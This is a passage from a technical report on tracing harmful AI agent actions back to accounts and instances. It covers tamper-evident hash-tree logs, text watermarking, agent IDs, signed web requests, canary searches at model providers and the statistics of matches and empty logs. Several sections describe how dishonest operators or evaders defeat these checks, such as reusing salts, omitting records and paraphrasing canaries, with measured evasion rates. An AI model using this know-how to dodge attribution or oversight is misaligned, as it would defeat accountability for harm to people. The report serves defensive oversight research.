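A dishonest operator might register five commitments to the same records, each with a different salt, and show the auditor only the one with the luckiest draw. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the audit draws 10%. A single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35, but with five draws the chance that at least one misses all ten is 0.88. To prevent this, the auditor and the operator agree on a name for each commitment in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. An agent log could use the account and the minute as the name.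 The scheme works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and the auditor asks the servers directly which commitment they hold.

Like any random sample, such an audit is much better at catching widespread falsification than a single false record.

The operator can also leave the email out before the first hash, and no later step would reveal this. Publishing the number of outgoing emails with each root would be a partial check, since the mail gateway could compare it with its own count. A difference of one would show that something was wrong in that minute, but not which instance was responsible.

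### Checking the customer's own copy

Suppose the sampling rule wrongly classified the email as inconsequential, so the operator deleted the text of its record. The customer still has the file, which can replace the missing text.

As with the trimmed records described earlier, the operator can search its stored hashes for the file, but it has to rehash the file with the salt for each record from that minute. Even for the whole platform, this would take about 1.4 seconds, calculated from the speed that Karamuk and colleagues measured. One record matches, and its instance number is 48213.

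The operator then sends the customer the instance number, the salt, the hash of the other fields and about 30 hashes from the tree. The customer hashes the file with the salt, combines the result with the instance number and the other fields' hash to get the leaf, and uses the tree hashes to compute the root. If this matches the root that the outside party has held since 14:33, the operator had by then committed to a record linking this file to instance 48213, so it can't have chosen which instance to blame after the complaint. It could still have recorded the wrong instance at 14:32, but it would have needed a reason to do so before anybody complained.

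This check depends on keeping the instance number unhashed. If the operator kept only a single hash of the whole record, the customer couldn't reproduce that hash from the file, and nobody could identify the instance.

If the operator reports that nothing matched, the customer can't check this without the secret key behind the salts. An auditor who had the key and all the stored hashes could rebuild the tree, confirm that its root equals the anchored one, and repeat the search. This would show whether the operator had committed to a record of the file. An altered file or an email sent outside the logged path would still produce no match.

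### Lost and erased records

Hashes can reveal a missing record but can't restore it, so the operator also needs copies that no single fault or employee can destroy together. If a storage failure destroys some of the tree's hashes, the proofs for other records may fail too, because they use those hashes. A separate copy of the tree's upper levels would limit the damage. Storing every level above blocks of 1,024 records takes about 62 megabytes a day (calculated). A damaged block then affects only the proofs for its own records.

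Some deletion is deliberate, to comply with a retention limit or a person's request for erasure. In *aiAuthZ*, a scheduled process erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps the rows themselves, and it logs each erasure. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover digests of the contents, and those digests remain. An investigator can therefore distinguish a scheduled erasure from an unexplained gap.

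### Four levels of protection, and what they cost

*Auditable Agents* grades the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Somebody can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

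The scale covers what happens to a record after it is written. The falsified aider logs were at Level 2, and signing them would have raised them to Level 3 without making them any more accurate. If the operator is dishonest, a Level 2 log with an anchor held elsewhere is probably better evidence than a Level 3 log signed with a key that only the operator holds.

The Aegis gateway described earlier signs and chains its records, which puts it at Level 3. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 5% of calls delayed by more than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% by more than 23.1. The delay includes extracting text from the call, sending it to the gateway and back, classifying it and checking it against policy. Nian and colleagues don't give a separate figure for signing and chaining, but it is probably a small part of the delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73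 microseconds to add a record to a hash chain in another system. At that rate, an instance taking 10,000 actions a day would spend about 7 milliseconds of it on that step (calculated).

### Identifying an agent from its text

Sometimes the investigator has only text that an agent wrote, without names or logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it.

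A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by scoring every possible token and choosing among those with high scores. The method uses an agent's secret key to raise some scores slightly and lower others. The favoured tokens also depend on the preceding token, so the agent doesn't simply overuse certain words. An auditor who has all the keys later checks how strongly each key would have favoured the tokens in the text. These values average above zero for the true author's key and about zero for any other key. The auditor's software averages them over 64 tokens at a time and looks for places where the agent with the highest average changes.

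In a simplified version, each key favours half the vocabulary at every step. A wrong key would favour about 32 of 64 tokens by chance. A count of 38 for the true key would be weak evidence, but 380 out of 640 would leave little doubt.

The method needs the cooperation of whoever can adjust the model's scores while it writes, which for a hosted model would be the provider. The experiments used groups of four to six agents, all running the small Llama-3.1-8B model and arranged in a star, chain or tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two existing watermarking methods that the researchers adapted. Random guessing would get 25% right with four agents and 17% with six.

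In a second experiment, the researchers gave a language model transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent had caused each failure. The model answered correctly 33% to 54% of the time when the transcripts included the agents' names, and 0% to 4% when the names were removed. Using the hidden signal in place of names raised accuracy to between 21.5% and 24.5%. This should be compared with the 33% to 54% achieved with names, which shows that much of the error comes from the difficulty of assigning blame. *Auditable Agents* calls the result "agent-level attribution", which makes it look like a fall from the accuracy of over 80% in the first experiment, but that experiment used different data and measured how well the writer of each token could be identified.

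The signal survives some editing. In tests where the auditor already knew where each agent's part began and ended, cutting a quarter of the text reduced token accuracy by 0.6%, and translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by 5.3%. Nian and colleagues didn't test deliberate forgery or removal, and they assume the agents are honest.

They also tested at most 14 candidate keys, and adding keys within that range made almost no difference. With 100,000 instances, some wrong keys would score highly by luck. If the scores are roughly normal, it would take about seven times as much text as with 14 candidates for the true author's key to match the best wrong key's score (calculated). The email with the customer's file may contain only a sentence or two from the agent, and the file carries no signal if a person wrote it.

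## Linking an outside event to an account at the model provider

A customer can't use even a well-protected log without knowing whose log to ask for. The customer has the email and the model provider has the account records, but neither can match them. To link them, either agents have to identify themselves in advance, or somebody has to give the provider something to search for afterwards.

### Identifiers that travel with the agent

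*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) describes an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string made of a code for the system and a code for the instance. The attributes are any information that could help whoever deals with the agent, such as past incidents or the IDs of agents it has created. The agent presents its ID to each service it uses, and the service can store the ID with its record of the request.

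In one hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, a user starts an agent that creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service, which adds it to the call record. When victims complain, the police take these IDs to the AI companies and follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the police could have tried to trace the calls through network addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time.

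The links between agents may be incomplete even if everyone is honest. A customer can combine several hosted instances into a larger system on its own machines, and the company hosting the instances may not notice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) also pointed out that there was no method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments with IDs, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions or contact with people. A service could limit how often agents without IDs use it, instead of refusing them altogether.

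Few agents identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 21 had no documented default practice for disclosing that they are AI. Only seven published both the network addresses they use and a stable user-agent string, which is the name a program gives when it requests a web page. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

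### Signed web requests

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but a signature copied onto a different message should fail verification. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing signatures for automated web traffic. The group's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is dated 1 September 2026 and is still a work in progress.

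The method has three steps:

1. The agent's owner creates a private and a public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that web address, along with the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from the address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

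The web address becomes the agent's identifier. The owner can replace its keys without losing that identity, because the address stays the same.

A valid signature shows the site that somebody with a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the request.

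What an investigator can conclude from a signature depends on which parts of the request the agent signed. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the name of the site it is contacting. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature to send different content to another page on the same site until the signature expires. (Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours.) So if a stolen file arrives at a website with a minimal signature, the site can't conclude that the signer sent that file. Signing the full page address and a digest of the content as well would provide much stronger evidence, but the draft requires neither.

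The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. When an investigator looks into a complaint that arrives on day 45, the owner may already have replaced the key and removed the old one, leaving nobody able to check the signature. A site that wants to use signatures as evidence should store the public key with the request.

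A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. An investigator could find a contact address there, but the agent's owner fills in the card, so a dishonest owner could give a false name.

Signatures usually won't identify an instance or an employee. Meunier and Major's draft doesn't cover delegation or how to authenticate human users, and they advise against tying a key to a specific person. An operator could overcome this limit by giving instance 48213 its own key and keeping the register described earlier. The draft also covers only web requests, so signatures would help if an agent had uploaded the customer's file to a website, but not if it had emailed the file.

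The working group may not settle on identification alone. A July meeting agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to signed requests and a proposal for anonymous bot authentication. A site that accepted anonymous credentials would presumably have less information to give an investigator.

### Missing and borrowed identifiers

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender of an unsigned request, not even whether it is a person or a program. A missing signature also doesn't rule out an operator that normally signs its traffic, since nothing forces the operator to sign every request. Their draft is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and any owner can abandon one web address and start again at another.

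A borrowed ID can mislead an investigator more than a missing one. Chan and colleagues note that owners could lend out their IDs, though they may hesitate because a borrower could damage the ID's reputation. An attacker could also copy an innocent user's ID, and that user, if accused, might lack the money or expertise to show what was wrong with the ID system. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID probably shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive.

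An identifier can reduce days of searching to one enquiry when the operator is honest, but to trace an operator who is hiding, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the operator chooses to send.

### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron et al.) proposes a protocol in which an investigator plants a canary in content for the agent to read. To act on that content, the agent has to pass it to its model, so the canary ends up in the provider's log beside an account number. Watermarks in a model's output can't identify the account, because at best they show which model wrote a text, and thousands of customers may use that model.

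The protocol involves an investigating authority, a provider that hosts the model, an agent, and the agent's operator. It assumes that the provider logs model inputs by session and account and searches those logs honestly, and that the operator can't alter the provider's log or see the authority's request. The authority must also control something the agent will read.

The simplest signal is a lexical canary, an exact string such as a random code, a filename or a case number. The customer could reply to the stray email and mention the case number "RX-7741-KD". If one of the operator's agents reads the replies, that string enters its model's input, and the provider can search for it.

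A passage the agent has already read can serve the same purpose if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions searched. If the model read the customer's file before the agent sent it, the provider could search for a distinctive sentence from the file, and the customer wouldn't need to send anything. However, an agent can attach a file without its model reading any of it.

Ordinary processing can destroy an exact string. Speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and an agent in a long conversation may replace the early messages with a summary. So Chocron and colleagues also use semantic canaries, which are properties of meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page. The provider detects each property with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise it. Many callers are angry, so a single semantic canary can't identify a session,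 and the protocol relies on a combination of them.

### Drawing k signals and requiring m of them

The authority first compiles a list of $n$ candidate properties that suit the setting. In the experiments, $n$ was 30 for conversations and 28 for web pages. Chocron and colleagues checked how often each property occurred in 500 ordinary items and dropped those that were unusually rare or common.

From this list, the authority draws $k$ properties at random and keeps the draw, $K$, secret from the operator. If $P(x)$ is the set of properties that the provider's classifiers find in session $x$, the session matches when

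$$|P(x) \cap K| \ge m$$

The session must contain at least $m$ of the $k$ planted properties. An operator can know the whole list of candidates, $k$ and $m$ without knowing which properties were drawn. With 28 candidates and $k = 5$, there are 98,280 possible draws.

Choosing $m$ involves a compromise between missing the right session and returning wrong ones. The table below shows the effect for $k = 5$. It assumes that the classifiers detect each planted property 90% of the time, that they find each property in 20% of unrelated sessions, and that the properties occur independently. (These rates are invented.)

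| Required matches, $m$ | Chance of finding the marked session | Share of unrelated sessions returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Real properties tend to occur together, which makes false matches more common than this calculation suggests. In one experiment, the classifiers found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in sessions where nobody had planted anything. If the properties were independent, requiring five out of seven would have returned about 0.8% of those sessions (calculated), but Chocron and colleagues measured 3.8%.

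The authority also records the time $\tau$ at which the agent read the canaries. The provider then searches only sessions active between $\tau - \delta$ and $\tau + \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for queueing delays and inaccurate clocks. A narrow window reduces the work and leaves fewer unrelated sessions that could match by chance. The window would help less on the example platform, where the average instance acts every nine seconds. If the instances work steadily, nearly all 100,000 would be active during even a one-minute window.

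### From injection to a ranked list

The protocol has four steps:

1. **Inject.** The authority receives a report of harm and works out what the agent reads. It then draws the canaries and plants them there.
2. **Request.** It sends the draw, the time window and the threshold $m$ to each participating provider.
3. **Search.** Each provider counts how many of the drawn canaries appear in the inputs of every session in the window.
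4. **Return.** The provider ranks the sessions that reach the threshold. It can act against the accounts itself or pass the list to the authority for further investigation.

Injection is easiest when the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or telephone agent does, because the authority can start a conversation and know exactly when the agent read its words. If the agent only visits sites and contacts people itself, the authority has to predict where it will go next and plant canaries there. It also needs an alert, such as a notification that a file was opened, to learn when the agent read one. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, which makes the search more likely to fail but doesn't create a false match.

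The search finds the session that read the canary, which may not be the session that caused the harm. If the account's 20 instances share a mailbox, instance 48190 might read the customer's reply even though 48213 sent the file. The provider would identify the right account, but identifying the instance that sent the file would require the operator's log.

Some providers may not have sessions to search. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably group the calls that arrive through its public API. A provider can still search individual calls for an exact string. Semantic canaries spread over several messages are harder to find in individual calls, but agents usually resend the earlier conversation with each call, so one late call may contain them all.

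### Results in three settings

Searching for exact strings worked very well when the operator didn't interfere. Chocron and colleagues report that the search found every reference code they planted in a conversation and every random code they planted in a server's response. Web agents often strip a page down before their model sees it, which can remove a code. Even when another language model did the stripping, the visible codes with reported results still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time. In tests with up to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions.

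They then tested semantic canaries in three settings:

- For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic exchanges of twelve turns each with a small language model, and used about 180,000 unmarked ones to measure false matches.
- For web pages, they planted canaries in a sample of 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Another 200,000 or so unmarked pages provided the false-match rate.
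- For cyber sessions, they ran an agent on 15 hacking puzzles that they had built in an isolated environment. They measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions, after using another 150 to set the classifiers' thresholds.

With $k = 5$ and an operator that made no attempt to evade the search, they obtained these results:

| Setting | Required matches, $m$ | Marked items recovered | False-match rate |
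|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The three recovery rates are not equally precise. In the cyber setting, the search found 27 of 28 marked sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99% (calculated). The false-match rate in that setting is also coarse, because one session in 150 changes it by 0.7 percentage points.

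The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones in the comparison, and Chocron and colleagues ran no tests with matched lengths. The classifiers may have recovered some marked items partly because they had more text to read. If longer texts also trigger more properties by chance, unmarked texts as long as the marked ones would have higher false-match rates.

In the cyber setting, the researchers discarded any marked page on which the classifier detected none of the planted properties. This could only have improved the result, though probably not by much, since a match needed four properties. No test used a commercial provider's log.

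For web pages, requiring all five canaries instead of four lowered the false-match rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but it also lowered recovery from 96.9% to 86.3%. Planting more canaries helped with conversations, where $k = 9$ and $m = 4$ gave 99.4% recovery. Even at a false-match rate of 1.5%, a provider searching thousands of sessions would get many wrong ones, which limits how much a single match can prove.

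### Operators who try to avoid a match

Chocron and colleagues don't rely on exact strings against an operator that wants to evade the search, because text can lose a string and keep its meaning. They tested semantic canaries against evaders with different amounts of knowledge, again with $k = 5$ and the same thresholds:

| Setting | No evasion | Evader knows only that canaries may be present | Evader knows the full list of candidates |
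|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyber sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The 19.2% figure is a serious weakness because scams and harassment take place in conversations, and the people who run them have a strong motive to hide. Chocron and colleagues explain that a web page shows its purpose in many places, such as headings and menus, while a short conversation may show each property only once.

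More canaries help here too, and evading them degrades the messages the agent receives. In a separate conversation test with $k = 9$, an evader who knew the list reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. The messages that reached its agent were about twice as long as the originals and had lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scammer's agent would probably make mistakes with that much missing. But nobody measured how much evasion degraded the messages when it reduced recovery to 19.2%.

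In the cyber setting, evasion lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17% with $k = 6$, and from 31% to 9% with $k = 7$. With $k = 5$, the agent solved slightly more puzzles with evasion (25.0%) than without (21.4%). The difference is one puzzle in 28 attempts, so it is probably noise, but it means the 71.4% in the table came with no measured drop in puzzles solved.

An evader who knows the list, $k$ and $m$ can avoid every match, but only by giving up much of its ordinary material. With thresholds set for few false matches, this meant losing 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of cyber sessions. The deterrent effect depends on the operator. A scammer who had to abandon 84% of conversations would lose most of the business, while somebody collecting web pages in bulk might easily replace the lost pages with others.

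### Agents that nobody can reach

The authority plants its canaries after it hears about the harm, so the protocol works only if the agent comes back. Scammers, harassers and persistent intruders often do. But the agent that sent the customer's file may have finished its task within minutes, two days before anybody complained. If the operator's agents don't read replies, or the operator has closed the mailbox, the customer has nowhere to put a canary.

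The provider could then search for text from the original event, such as a sentence from the file in its stored inputs or the wording of the email in its stored outputs. This works only if the provider still has the text. If an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, there is no provider to ask, and an operator that uses several providers can be traced only through those that take part in the search.

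The authority also has to trust the provider. The search runs on the provider's systems, so an empty result could mean that no session matched, that a classifier failed, or that the provider didn't want to expose a large customer. The authority could test this by opening an ordinary account, having a harmless agent read a second set of canaries, and requesting a search for those. If the provider doesn't return the test session, the authority has good reason to doubt its other answers. A provider that recognised the test account could return that session and still withhold others, so the authority should open the account under a name the provider doesn't know.

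### When the provider keeps a sample

The experiments assume that the provider has every session in the time window. If it keeps only a share $r$ of sessions, chosen at random, and a search of the full log would recover a share $R$ of marked sessions, then

$$P(\text{recovery}) = r \times R$$

If the provider keeps only 10% of sessions, the 96.4% for conversations falls to about 9.6%, and the 19.2% for an evader who knows the list falls to 1.9%. Both reduced figures are calculated. Better classifiers could add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 9.6%, because they can't exceed the 10% of sessions that the provider kept.

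This applies when the provider keeps or drops whole sessions. If it samples individual calls instead, an exact string may remain in the logs much more often. Suppose the agent reads a message containing the case number "RX-7741-KD" and makes 20 calls with that message in the input. A 10% sample of calls would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

If the agent keeps returning, the authority can also try again. Each new session with canaries has a 9.6% chance of recovery, so about 30 sessions would give a 95% chance of recovering at least one. That might be realistic for an agent that harasses somebody every day, but hardly for one that reads a single reply.

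A better solution is to store every call for a short period. When the authority can contact the agent directly, it decides when to plant the canaries, so it can ask the provider beforehand to store everything for those two minutes. On the example platform this would be about 1.4 million actions, or 139 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each, and the provider could delete them after the search. An operator can't do the same for an ordinary harmful action, because nobody knows in advance when it will happen.

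Linking an event to an account is harder when the authority has to wait for the agent to find a planted file. The provider would then need to hold recent calls briefly until the alert arrived. Some of the classifiers in the experiments also use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so a provider using those classifiers would have to hold the activations too.

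### Who may ask for a search

The same search could expose people whose agents have done nothing wrong. If providers answered every request, anyone with a website could plant canaries on a page and learn which accounts' agents had read it. A company might use this to identify a competitor's research agents, or a government might use it to find out who had asked an AI assistant to summarise a banned newspaper.

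Chocron and colleagues recommend that providers accept requests only from authorised parties and keep an auditable record of each request. A match should go through the provider's abuse team or a legal process before anyone acts on it. The search itself doesn't reveal the contents of unrelated sessions to the requesting party, and operators don't have to register or identify themselves in advance.

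Agent IDs need similar safeguards. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal a company's database linking IDs to user accounts, or that a government could force the company to reveal particular users. Services could also record IDs and track an agent from site to site, much as websites use cookies to track people. The canary protocol avoids this constant exposure because an ordinary session has no identifier that outsiders can see.

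Somebody still has to decide who counts as an authorised party. It would be sensible to require a court order before a provider reveals an account holder's name, but getting one could take longer than the provider keeps its logs. The provider could preserve the matching sessions immediately and wait for the order before disclosing anything.

In many cases the provider wouldn't need to disclose a name. If the operator of account 0417 is honest, the provider can forward the complaint to the operator and ask it to check its own log for the email. The customer would learn only that the provider had contacted somebody.

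Chocron and colleagues also say that the threshold should depend on the consequences of a false match. With web pages and $k = 5$, a provider might preserve the records of every session with four canaries, accepting the 10.6% false-match rate because preserving them does little harm to an innocent customer. Before suspending an account, it could require all five canaries and have a person read the session.

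## How much a match or a missing record proves

Suppose the customer plants canaries in a reply, and the provider searches 20,000 active sessions for the one that read them. Chocron and colleagues measured that, in conversations, the search finds 96.4% of marked sessions and wrongly matches 1.5% of unmarked ones. At those rates, about 300 unmarked sessions will match, and the marked one probably will too. A match picked at random then has about a 0.3% chance of being the marked session (calculated).

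Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence. Its odds form compares two hypotheses, $H$ (this session read the canaries) and $H'$ (it didn't), given some evidence $E$ (it matched):

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(H')}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, here 1 to 19,999, which compare how likely the hypotheses were before the search. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a match is under each hypothesis. It equals 0.964/0.015, or about 64. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 311.

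The probability that a matching session is the right one depends on how likely it was to be the right one before the match, as well as on how often innocent sessions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a match is 98.5% likely to be right because only 1.5% of innocent sessions match. In its example, 5% of unrelated people would match the blood at a crime scene. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, a match raises that to 17%, rather than the 95% the fallacy would give.

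A match with a likelihood ratio of 64 is still useful, even though 300 innocent sessions also match, when other evidence has already shortened the list. If only 50 of the sessions had used a mail tool in the right minute, a match would raise the probability for one of them from 2% to 57% (calculated).

The same arithmetic limits intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the share of real alarms depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on how many intrusions are missed. Several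 of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

### Stricter settings and second rounds

Chocron and colleagues also tested a stricter setting for conversations, with nine canaries of which six must match. It finds 79% of marked sessions and wrongly matches 0.2% of unmarked ones. If the agent keeps replying, the authority can also plant a fresh set of canaries and search again. The table assumes that the rounds are independent, and everything in it is calculated from the two pairs of measured rates:

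| Search | Chance of finding the right session | Innocent sessions expected to match | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, looser setting | 96% | 300 | 0.3% |
| One round, stricter setting | 79% | 40 | 2% |
| Match in both of two stricter rounds | 62% | 0.08 | 89% |
| Match in at least two of three stricter rounds | 89% | 0.24 | 79% |

A match in one stricter round has a likelihood ratio of 395, and matches in two rounds have a combined ratio of 395 × 395, or about 156,000. Requiring both matches misses the right session 38% of the time, so requiring two matches out of three rounds may be better if the agent stays in contact long enough.

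These results also assume that the agent uses this provider. If the chance of that is even, the 89% falls to 80%, and it falls further to 66% if the false-match rate on real traffic is 0.4% instead of 0.2%. The higher rate is quite possible, because the 0.2% was measured on synthetic conversations.

The strength of a match also depends on how far a session exceeds the threshold. In the earlier web-page results, all five canaries appeared in 86.3% of marked pages and 2.0% of unmarked ones, a likelihood ratio of 43. Exactly four appeared in 10.6% of marked pages and 8.6% of unmarked ones (the results for at least four minus those for all five), a ratio of only about 1.2. Providers should therefore report the exact count, because "at least four" hides this difference.

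### Are two rounds independent?

In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paediatrician had testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is correct only if the deaths were independent, but a family's genes or surroundings might make both more likely. Clark's conviction was overturned on appeal.

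Two canary rounds could go wrong in the same way, because some innocent sessions match far more easily than others. A long, varied conversation shows many of the candidate properties, so it tends to match any draw. Suppose that 1% of innocent sessions match 15% of the time and the other 99% match 0.05% of the time. The average is still 0.2%, so a single round looks the same as before. But about 4.5 innocent sessions now match both rounds instead of 0.08, and the chance that a session matching both is the right one falls from 89% to 12% (calculated from these invented rates).

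The authority draws its canaries afresh each time, so two rounds can be independent for any one session. But the average false-match rate is wrong for a session that matches by chance unusually often or rarely. The provider can estimate a separate rate for each session by scoring it against, say, 1,000 random draws that nobody planted. If a session matches 150 of those draws, its false-match rate is about 15%, so its two matches with the planted canaries prove little.

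The provider should run the decoys on text from before the canaries arrived, because planted properties can also match a decoy. In one test with nine canaries and a threshold of five, marked conversations matched a different draw 1.9% of the time.

It could also count double matches directly by running two draws on sessions that contain no canaries. In 180,000 such sessions, we would expect about 0.7 double matches if the draws were independent and about 41 under the mixture above (calculated). Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that security researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. For canaries, this would mean reading the double-matched sessions to find out what they have in common.

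### When the signal is a random string

Accidental matches hardly matter when the string is random and the match is exact. The random codes that Chocron and colleagues planted in server responses have about $5 \times 10^{36}$ possible values. Even the pattern of a case number like "RX-7741-KD" allows 4.6 billion. If the 20,000 sessions contained two million other codes of that pattern, chosen at random, the expected number of accidental matches would be 0.0004 (calculated), so one match would outweigh the prior odds of 1 to 19,999.

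A match can still point to the wrong account. The customer might forward the reply to a colleague whose AI assistant summarises it, which puts the string into an uninvolved session. The provider might attach the right session to the wrong account. If one search in 50 returns only a wrong account for reasons like these, a match is right 98% of the time, and a longer string can't improve that.

In early DNA cases, several experts testified that false positives were impossible, a claim now widely recognised as wrong in principle. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken show in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that even a small probability of a false positive can greatly change the value of a match as evidence. A provider reporting a string match should therefore estimate the error rate of its whole procedure, which it could do by running searches for test accounts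 whose owners it already knows.

### What an empty log proves

Suppose the customer is 90% sure that one of the instances under account 0417 sent the file, and the operator searches its log and finds nothing. If none of them sent it, the log was certain to have no record. If one did, the chance of having no record is one minus the chance that the operator captured it, written $c$ here. The likelihood ratio for guilt is therefore

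$$\frac{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{innocent})} = \frac{1-c}{1} = 1-c$$

With a 1% random sample, this is 0.99, which is almost no evidence of innocence. A log that captures more can say much more by its silence:

| What the operator keeps | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the account is responsible, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of actions | 0.99 | 89.9% |
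| Consequential actions, with 90% capture | 0.10 | 47% |
| A digest of every outgoing file, with 98% capture | 0.02 | 15% |
| The same digests, but with a 30% chance that a guilty operator withheld the record | 0.31 | 74% |

All of these figures are calculated. The 98% allows for files that changed on the way and emails that left by an unlogged route. A Bloom filter would work as well as a list here, because it never misses a stored item.

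The last row shows how much the value of an empty log depends on trust in the operator. Even capturing every action doesn't help if the operator would have left the record out anyway. An anchored commitment and an independent search help here mainly by lowering that 30%.

When the operator searches the logs of all 20 instances and finds nothing, the account as a whole is less likely to be responsible, but the search doesn't clear any instance relative to the others. If one of the 20 did it, its record must be missing, and it could be any of them.

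A missing record is stronger evidence of innocence when the agent would have acted many times. With the same 1% sample, an instance that sent 300 stolen files would have no record of those transfers in the sample only 4.9% of the time. Finding no record in even a small sample can therefore make a mass theft unlikely, but it leaves a single theft about as likely as before.

How much a failed match proves also depends on how well the canary search detects sessions that read the canaries. At the looser setting for conversations, a failed match lowers the odds that a session read the canaries to about 4% of their previous value. Against an evader who knows the candidate list, recovery was only 19.2%, so a failed match lowers the odds only to 82% of their previous value. The 4% and 82% figures are calculated.

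Axelsson points out that the absence of an alarm can be less reassuring than it looks. Intrusions are so rare in the network he describes that nearly every record without an alarm is harmless, however well the detector works. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. An operator could truthfully publish a similar figure without having learned anything about its agents.

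### Finding nothing in a random sample

An auditor may have a more general question than who sent one email, such as how often an account's agents do harm. Suppose the auditor reads $n$ randomly chosen records and finds no harmful ones. If a share $p$ of all actions were harmful, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

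By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in $n$ independent cases, its true rate is no higher than $3/n$, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

If the auditor reads 3,000 records from the average account and finds no harmful ones, up to one action in 1,000 could still be harmful. At 200,000 actions a day, that is up to 200 harmful actions daily. The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every harmful record they read. If they would notice only 80% of them, the limit rises to $3.75/n$, or 250 a day (calculated).

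The rule also applies to tests of the search. If a provider tries a canary search on 150 unmarked sessions and gets no false matches, the false-match rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, a search of 20,000 unmarked sessions would produce about 400 false matches.

The rule uses only the sample, so it can be very pessimistic when the auditor already has other relevant evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines how to include such evidence. Suppose long experience with similar accounts suggests a rate of about one harmful action in 100,000, and the auditor gives that experience the weight of 100,000 records. After 3,000 clean records, the estimate barely changes, to about one in 103,000, and the 95% limit is about one in 34,000 instead of the rule's one in 1,000 (calculated). These figures depend on the account really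 resembling the others, and an operator hiding harmful actions would benefit if the auditor wrongly assumed that it did.

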